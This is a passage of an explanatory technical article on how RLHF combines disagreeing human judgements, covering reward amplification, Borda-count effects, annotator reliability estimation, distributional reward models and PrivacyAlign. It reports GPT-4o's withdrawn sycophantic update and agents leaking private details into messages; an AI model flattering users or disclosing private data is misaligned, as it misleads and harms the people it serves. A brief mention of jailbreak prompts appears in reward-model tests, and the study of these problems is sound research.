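where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. If d is the reward gap between the "safe" answer and the warning, the quantity to maximise is 3 ln σ(d) + 2 ln(1 − σ(d)). It peaks when σ(d) = 3/5, which gives

d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

A real reward model also learns from many other prompts, so its reward gap for this prompt would differ somewhat. But at this stage, the rewards still reflect how close the vote was.

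The next stage exaggerates the gap. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the objective and its exact solution. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the starting model, training maximises

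average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the best π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and τ is 0.1. The odds in favour of the "safe" answer become exp(0.405/0.1) ≈ 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The trained assistant therefore says the drugs are safe together about 98% of the time, though only 60% of reviewers approved that answer. A 4 to 1 vote would raise this to over 99.99%, so users could hardly tell a narrow majority from a wide one. With τ at 1, the assistant would give that answer 60% of the time, matching the reviewers.

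*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general rule for two possible answers. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power 1/τ. The paper describes this as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it said "safe" 99% of the time and the reviewers voted 3 to 2 for the warning, the trained assistant would still say "safe" about 63% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. An answer with zero probability in the starting model still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward. An assistant whose training text ended before March 2026 would almost never produce a sentence about the new guideline,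 so training could rarely reward one.

### The hidden Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model ranks the majority's choice first when there are only two answers, but may not when there are three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied choices that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A guideline that only one reviewer has read is hidden context, and so is the annotator's identity. *PEBS* (2026) notes that standard training drops this identity when it pools everyone's votes. The resulting reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual annotator.

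Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of answer a is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) × the sum over all b of P(a over b),

where |A| is the number of answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

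Suppose the clinic adds a third answer to the comparison. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 prefer "safe together", then "check with a pharmacist first", then "never combine". Reviewers 4 and 5 prefer "check with a pharmacist first", then "never combine", then "safe together". The table shows the share of reviewers who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Preferred to "safe together" | Preferred to "check first" | Preferred to "never combine" | Average |
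|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe together" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Check first" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Never combine" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Safe together" beats each of the other answers by 3 votes to 2, yet "check first" wins more votes on average and gets the highest reward. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that 58% of people prefer "check first" to "safe together", but only 40% of the reviewers did. Removing "never combine", which no reviewer ranked first, would reverse the result. What the assistant learns about two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

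In this example, the Borda count favours a cautious compromise, which most people would probably welcome. But it also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If reviewers 1, 2 and 3 guessed how the votes would be combined, they could falsely rank "check first" last. That would lower its average to 40%, and "safe together" would win with 60%.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one point from a paragraph about the grant, while each of the others gains 50. Including the paragraph adds 9.2 points per student on average, but the vote is 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot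 learns to leave it out.

The researchers proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree when the hidden context causes the same spread of opinion about every answer. A rule that plays down extreme views also has some merit, since the alternative could let a small group with very strong preferences decide.

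The researchers found a practical cost in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts. One trained only on the helpfulness votes did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both, with no record of which instruction each rater had followed, for 25.1%. The harmlessness model wasn't a usable substitute, because it judged helpfulness no better than a coin toss. (The paper's remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.)

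### Estimating who is reliable

Giving reliable people more weight makes sense only if the question has a correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: they can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority over what the system should do. The pharmacist's vote on drug safety is evidence, and her track record affects how much weight it deserves. She has no better claim than anyone else to be right about how long the answer should be.

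The standard method for estimating reliability comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often different observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. The problem is circular, because working out the true entries requires knowing which observers to trust, and vice versa. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts with a guess and improves both estimates in turn.

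Raykar and colleagues describe a version for yes-or-no questions. Each reviewer j has two unknown rates: αⱼ, the chance of approving an answer that is in fact safe, and βⱼ, the chance of rejecting one that is unsafe. Leaving out the classifier that they train at the same time, the steps are as follows:

1. For each answer i, set μᵢ, the probability that it is safe, to the share of reviewers who approved it. This is a majority vote in softer form.
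2. Estimate each reviewer's rates as if these probabilities were correct. αⱼ is the sum of μᵢ over the answers that reviewer j approved, divided by the sum of μᵢ over all the answers. βⱼ is the sum of 1 − μᵢ over the answers that reviewer j rejected, divided by the sum of 1 − μᵢ over all the answers.
3. Recalculate each μᵢ from the new rates. Multiply together the chances of every reviewer's actual vote if the answer were safe, do the same for the case in which it is unsafe, and compare the two products, taking into account how common safe answers are overall.
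4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The final result is a weighted vote. If a reviewer judges safe and unsafe answers with the same accuracy p, each of their votes shifts the log-odds by ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the other four reviewers 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the answer was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone voted. The pharmacist's objection multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and reviewer 5's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each of the three approvals divides the odds by 1.5. The result is

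(9 × 1.5) / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 4,

or odds of 4 to 1, so the minority is right with probability 0.8. The pharmacist's vote counts for as much as 5.4 of her colleagues' votes.

Dawid-Skene estimation can do considerably better than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in simulations with 12 annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. In one version, where the annotators missed true matches more often than they raised false alarms, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels. Majority vote and a vote weighted by a single reliability score each recovered 79.4%. In a different version without the two bad annotators, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

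Among later methods, GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. It assumes that an annotator of ability α labels an item of easiness β correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), in the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) explains that MACE looks for spammers by assuming that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise.

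### When the majority shares a mistake

The calculation for the pharmacist used her true accuracy. Dawid-Skene estimation has to infer that accuracy from how often she agrees with the others, and the estimate will be wrong if they share an outdated belief.

Suppose the five reviewers judge ten answers. Six concern drugs whose guidelines haven't changed, and everyone judges those correctly. The other four wrongly say it is safe to use a combination that a guideline withdrew in March 2026. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 approve all four because they use the same 2025 reference book. The pharmacist rejects all four, and reviewer 5 rejects two.

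| Reviewer | Agrees with the majority | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 4, the pharmacist | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

If the procedure starts from the majority's verdicts, it rates the pharmacist as the least reliable reviewer and the three with the old book as perfect. Recalculating the verdicts with these ratings doesn't change them, so the procedure stops. Raykar and colleagues recommend several restarts from different guesses, because the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best. But restarts wouldn't help here, because the wrong solution fits the data best. If errors are independent, three people who always agree are far more likely to be right together than to make the same four mistakes.

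Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence "is not true in general". Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors no matter how many judges vote, because the judges sometimes all shift toward the wrong answer together.

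They also tested six language models as judges, which tend to share mistakes because they have similar training data. On whether a passage answers a question, a plain majority vote was right 80% of the time, a reliability-weighted vote 82%, and a method that also estimates which judges vote alike 90%. For toxic comments, the figures were 69%, 72% and 79%, and for news summaries 60%, 61% and 68%. But this last method estimated these patterns from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, and five reviewers in a clinic are unlikely to each judge that many answers.

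If the clinic recorded each reviewer's source, the developers have an easier option. They can count the three approvals that came from one book as a single vote. With the accuracies from the earlier calculation, this raises the probability that the drugs are unsafe together from 0.8 to 0.9.

They still need evidence of the pharmacist's accuracy that doesn't come from her colleagues' votes, such as her results on questions with known answers. Raykar and colleagues' method can include this evidence as a prior, which works like a set of past results added to the count. If the pharmacist had answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly, her six agreements in ten would lower her estimated accuracy only from 90% to 87% (96/110). The answer key must be up to date, because one based on the 2025 book would count her correct answers as errors.

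Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability number for each annotator, so that careful annotators' choices count as stronger evidence. But a single number, even a well-estimated one, can't represent someone who is reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. A pharmacist, for example, may know a great deal about drug interactions and very little about insurance.

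### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene estimation to the training of chatbots. They start from the complaint that common methods reduce a 3 to 2 vote and a 5 to 0 vote to the same label and then train on both with equal force. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has three steps:

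1. For each annotator, the EM algorithm estimates how often they report "A is better", "tie" or "B is better" when each of these is the true verdict. Their reliability score is the average of the three rates at which they get it right.
2. The method infers the most probable verdict for each pair of answers and drops the pairs that come out as ties.
3. Each remaining pair gets a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If P₁ and P₂ are the reliability-weighted shares of the vote for the two answers, the agreement is s = 1 + P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1) at the default setting.

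By this formula, a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable people gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The paper also mentions rescaling the weights to a range of 0 to 1 but gives no details. The clinic's vote would get an even lower weight, because reliability scores of 0.9 for the pharmacist and 0.6 for the others leave the two sides almost level, at 45% and 55%. Even if step 2 correctly chose the pharmacist's side, step 3 would give the correction nearly the lowest possible weight.

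The researchers used the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues had examined, MultiPref (which has 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They then measured how often a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

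| Training data and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, without → with RGPO (%) | Arena-Hard win rate, without → with RGPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
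| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |

RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered the other four across all the methods, both datasets, a second language model and a third measure. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, only partly made up for a training run that had gone badly wrong, and the model still scored lower than it had before any preference training.

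It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which annotators to trust. RGPO classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each for an unweighted vote. It drops ties, so it trains on fewer, clearer examples. In separate tests of its parts with DPO on MultiPref, inferring the verdicts and dropping ties raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it only to 35.8%. Dropping the judgements that annotators had marked as unsure raised it to 36.1%, so simple filtering may not explain the whole gain.

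The HelpSteer2 results add to the doubt, because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as one annotator, as if the same person had given every first judgement and another every second. They argue that the positions differ systematically in how generous and how decisive the scores are. But a reliability score for "position 3" may combine many people, so it can't show which of them deserves trust. Knowing who the annotators are doesn't guarantee good estimates either. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate.

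RGPO also assumes that each pair has a true verdict. For matters of taste, a low reliability score may only mean that someone has unusual preferences. Because the tests measure how much a judge likes the answers, they can't show whether the method ever kept a correct minority from being outvoted.

### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

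OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test that separates the effects of these changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

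Collecting more ratings would not have removed this bias. Errors that point in different directions cancel out over many votes, but a liking for praise pushes many people's ratings the same way, as the 2025 reference book did with the clinic's three reviewers.

Users' approval also outweighed expert judgement in the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, completing the release on 25 April, and began to withdraw it three days later. It has since said that launching was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user tests look good. The testers' warning was easy to overrule partly because, like reviewer 5's unexplained objection, it contained no specific claim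 that anyone could check.

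## Training a model without reducing disagreement to one answer

Voting and reliability weighting both end with one preferred answer per prompt. That doesn't suit the reviewers' dispute about length, because a doctor may want two sentences where a patient wants two paragraphs. Developers can keep such disagreement in the training signal by training a reward model to predict how widely people's scores vary, telling it who is judging, or showing people's written reasons to the judge that scores new answers.

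### Acceptable answers that a vote discards

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three answers. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a brief reason, and could accept any number of answers. For 85 prompts (79%), training only on the winning answer would discard another answer that at least two of the three people also accepted.

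The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Each date is acceptable on one reading of the question, but a single-winner rule keeps only one date.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit. On the use of Malay in a private company, all three people accepted some practical advice. Two also accepted an answer about language and national identity because it explained why the issue causes tension. Chua and colleagues argue only that a vote count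 can't separate the valid losing answers from the invalid ones.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

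| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did, but it also supplied about three times as many training ratings. The unanimous set kept only around 15% of the answers. The average is a fairer comparison with majority vote because both give one rating per answer, and it still came close to the best result. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2. Including the dissenter's view even this slightly may have helped. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the new answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether those answers served people who disagreed any better.

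### How firmly standard reward models take sides

A reward model could still be useful if it scored two answers almost equally whenever people were divided over them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, using 500 held-out pairs from each of their two datasets. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. When each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the 0.86 points for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

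Reward models trained on every annotator's judgement, instead of the combined one, still failed to distinguish cases where annotators disagreed from cases where they agreed.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a bell curve of rewards instead of a single number. The mean μ represents how good people find the answer on the whole, and the standard deviation σ represents how much they differ. Training works as follows:

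1. The reward model reads answers A and B and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each.
2. The difference between the two rewards then has its own bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for the fact that a person tends to give similar answers similar scores. It is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.
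3. Fixed cut-offs divide this curve into five verdicts. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The negative side works the same way for B.
4. Training adjusts the predictions to reduce the KL divergence between the areas under the curve and the annotators' actual verdicts.

Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will significantly prefer either answer. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call it a tie, while 24% will significantly prefer A and 24% B. A Bradley-Terry model, which has one reward per answer, would predict an even split in both cases.

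To find divided pairs, the researchers calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a constant tuned on separate examples. A low value means the answers are close on average but people's opinions of them vary widely. For HelpSteer2, they also train a classifier to predict what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. They then multiply the predicted shares of 1s and 5s to measure how divisive an answer is.

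They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of divided pairs a detector catches against the share of agreed pairs it wrongly flags, as its threshold is loosened. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. If two divided pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two agreed pairs score 0.6 and 0.1, the divided pair scores higher in three of the four match-ups, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

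| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy (%) | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8 | 0.438 | 67.8 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, trained only on which answer won | 53.3 | 0.549 | 57.4 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, trained on all five verdicts | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
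| Five-rating classifier | – | – | 65.9 | 0.648 |

The paper reports that AUROC rose by about 0.16, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The gain on MultiPref did not lower accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher reward to the answer an annotator chose. The gain is smaller, at 0.12, when compared with Skywork, a larger published reward model that scored 0.494. Even the best detector gets about a third of the match-ups wrong. It is good enough for choosing which cases a person should look at first, but not for deciding automatically that a question has no single answer.

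The third row of the table shows how much the annotators' strength of preference matters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that wins and losses alone can't determine the spread. In a model of this kind,

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where r is an answer's mean reward, s is its standard deviation and Φ converts the result into a probability. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes can't fix the scale. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for slight and significant preferences do fix it.

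Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for single answers, such as "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it good?" Suppose an answer needs a reward of at least 0 to be acceptable and at least 1 to be good. If 84% of people find it acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean reward and standard deviation must both be about 1. If 60% find it acceptable and 40% find it good, the mean is about 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2, so the answer is more divisive.

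With these labels, models trained on MultiPref improved from 73.2% accuracy on the RewardBench test to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On another test, PPE-P, one version scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. Other AI models, not people, provided the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge of what makes a good answer.

A bell curve also has only one peak, whereas a divided group's ratings may have two. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24% of the answers in HelpSteer2 had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those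 whose ratings differed by at most one point.

### What the assistant does with a predicted spread

If developers train the assistant on the mean reward alone, the predicted disagreement has no effect on how it responds. Training can also make the assistant give the leading answer almost every time, even when the lead is as narrow as the clinic's 3 to 2 vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train several reward models whose combined choices match the observed split and keep a separate version of the assistant for each.

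Developers who want the assistant to hedge can reward answers that few people dislike. Suppose a short answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a medium-length one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The short answer has the higher mean, but at the 10th percentile (the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations) it scores −0.92 and the medium-length one scores 0.42. Fang and colleagues found that scoring at lower percentiles selected better answers, according to a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean and gained less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

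Developers could also send cases the model is uncertain about to a person, or train the assistant to ask a question such as "Is this for a doctor or a patient?" When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons their model was least certain about, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on the rest. Another option is to set a rule for divided cases, such as refusing whenever any annotator considers an answer unsafe.

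Common tests penalise assistants that ask for clarification or follow such a rule. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to ambiguous requests out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. For 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

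### Conditioning the reward on a person or group

A reward model can also take information about the annotator as an input. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a version in which

P(A over B) = σ(vᵀΘ(φ(A) − φ(B))).

Here φ turns an answer into a list of numbers, v is a list of facts about the user, and the table of weights Θ determines how much each fact changes the value of each feature of an answer. If v records whether the user is a doctor, the model can learn that doctors prefer short answers and patients prefer long ones, and the finished assistant adapts to the user. Without this information, the two preferences would cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the same point about users who prefer formal or casual answers.

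With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 features per answer, Θ has 81,920 entries. To reduce the number of values needed, researchers build Θ from a few underlying patterns. With two patterns, Θ takes only about 8,200 numbers to describe.

*PerSPL* (2026) groups existing methods for personal reward models by how they work with only tens of comparisons per person. Some give a shared model a description or examples of the user's preferences. Others add a small set of weights for each user. A third group trains a starting model that can adapt to a new user after a few examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) takes this last approach and allows 50 comparisons per new user in one experiment.

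Few people will make 50 comparisons for a clinic's assistant, and a handful of comparisons can be misleading. If someone prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time, there is still about a 16% chance that they will choose the longer one in at least three of five comparisons. The model also has to learn about many features besides length. Liu, Shi and Sun list as an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify a personal preference.

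Test results suggest that personal preferences are hard to learn. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models chose the right answer 70–75% of the time without any information about the user, because what people want overlaps with general ideas of a good answer. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points to personal preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from reward models trained to judge personalised answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the difficulty lies in the task.

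Pooling people into groups gives the model more data, but people within a group still disagree. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. But agreement on toxicity within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44). Knowing someone's politics or gender would therefore not help the assistant much in predicting how that person would rate a particular answer.

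Many methods also require a record of which annotator made each judgement, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out, but datasets such as HelpSteer2 don't include one. In the dispute about length, the assistant can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the user who the answer is for.

### When the dispute is about a fact

These methods would not help with drugs A and B. A reward model conditioned on the person would learn to reward calling the combination safe when reviewer 1, 2 or 3 asks and calling it unsafe when the pharmacist asks, although the risk to a patient's kidneys is the same in both cases. A model that hedged would give a vague answer to a question that the guideline settles.

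*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues another option, making a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's values. That is reasonable for opinions, but in the clinic it would mean telling 60% of users that the drugs are safe together.

The spread of the scores doesn't show what kind of dispute caused it. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that raters differed by at least two points on helpfulness for 43% of answers and on correctness for 42%. Developers therefore need to know the cause of a disagreement before they choose a training method, and should keep the spread only for disputes about taste and values. Some disputes that look factual come from unclear questions. If 1957 and 1963 each answer one reading of the question, an assistant can give both and explain what happened in each year.

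*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly suggests that a model should "revise only when given new evidence or argument". The pharmacist's guideline would meet this standard, but a user's mere insistence that the drugs were safe would not. Applying the standard in training requires a scorer that can read the evidence.

### Keeping the reasons in front of the judge

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method in which the judge reads people's reasons. It studies AI agents that search a user's files, email and calendar and then send a message for the user. Their messages often include private details that the recipient doesn't need. In one case, GPT-5.5, asked to write a grant application for a health fair, included the organisation's bank balance.

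The dataset has 1,350 scenarios invented by language models, each with two possible messages, and 3,516 annotations by 599 people. The researchers kept only scenarios in which an agent leaked something sensitive. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information or left out something the task required. They also chose the better message and explained their choice.

Annotators saw an AI-generated comparison of the two messages only after submitting these judgements. It listed the information in each message without saying what was private or relevant, and annotators could then revise their answers. This order lets people correct an oversight without the AI's comparison shaping their initial view. Agreement was fairly good on which message was better (kappa 0.61) and on leaks (0.56), but kappa was only 0.12 for omissions. This is partly because annotators marked omissions in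 only 16.5% of messages, which makes agreement by chance likely.

The researchers turned the annotations into a training signal in two ways. One was a judge, a language model whose weights don't change during training. To compare two new messages, it reads them along with the scenario, the two original messages, and all the annotations of those originals, including the written reasons. It then scores how much better one new message is than the other, from −2 to +2. Its instructions describe the annotations as "guidance, not ground truth", because annotators may disagree or miss things.

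The other was a reward model trained on the preferences and leak labels from the whole training set, but not on the written reasons. When it scored new messages, its only input was the scenario and the messages. Training raised its accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 43–52% to 77–83%.

The judge and the reward model were used in the same way to train agents. For each scenario, the agent writes four messages, and the judge or reward model compares every pair in both orders. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. A penalty for very short messages stops the agent from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

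The table shows, for 200 test scenarios, the share of messages that neither leaked private information nor left out anything necessary. The string-matching reward, from earlier work, checks for listed words that a message should or shouldn't contain.

| Agent | Before training (%) | String matching (%) | Trained reward model (%) | Judge with annotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
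| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 21.9 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

The judge with annotations gave the best result for all three agents. It beat the trained reward model largely because it led to fewer omissions. With Nemotron, both methods cut leaks from 56% to about 28%, but omissions rose from 53% to 62% with the trained reward model and fell to 51% with the judge.

This doesn't prove that the written reasons made the difference. The judge could read the omission labels as well as the reasons, but the researchers left those labels out of the reward model's training because there were too few of them. The models that scored the final test also read human annotations, so they may have favoured agents trained by a judge that did the same.

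Separate tests show that the annotations improve judging. When four language models judged new messages, their average agreement with each other on leaks rose from a kappa of 0.47 without annotations to 0.71 with them. The judges might have agreed more only because they had all read the same notes, so their verdicts were also compared with the researchers' own careful labels for 60 messages. Agreement with these labels on leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when a judge could read the annotations of the other message in the pair, which is the setup closest to how the method works in training. The annotators' majority verdict agreed more closely with the labels, at 0.62, but it exists only for messages that people have already judged.

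When annotators disagree, the judge weighs their notes and gives one score, so the trained agent learns one way of handling each scenario and doesn't adapt to individual users. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that combining people's preferences into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement about privacy. Developers who want a particular policy could write it into the judge's instructions, for example by telling it to treat a detail as private if any annotator does.

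In the clinic, such a judge could read that a March 2026 guideline withdrew the combination and prefer a new answer that warns against it. But reviewers 2 and 3 might also have written notes citing their 2025 reference book. The judge would then have two sourced notes for the old answer and one against it, and PrivacyAlign's instructions would leave it to use its own best judgement.

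## Settling a conflict by comparing the reasons

If a judge only counted the notes for and against the assistant's answer, the clinic would be voting again. Votes can only be added up, but a single new reason can overturn any number of old ones by showing that they are false, limiting them to certain patients, or replacing them because they are out of date.

### Arguments and attacks

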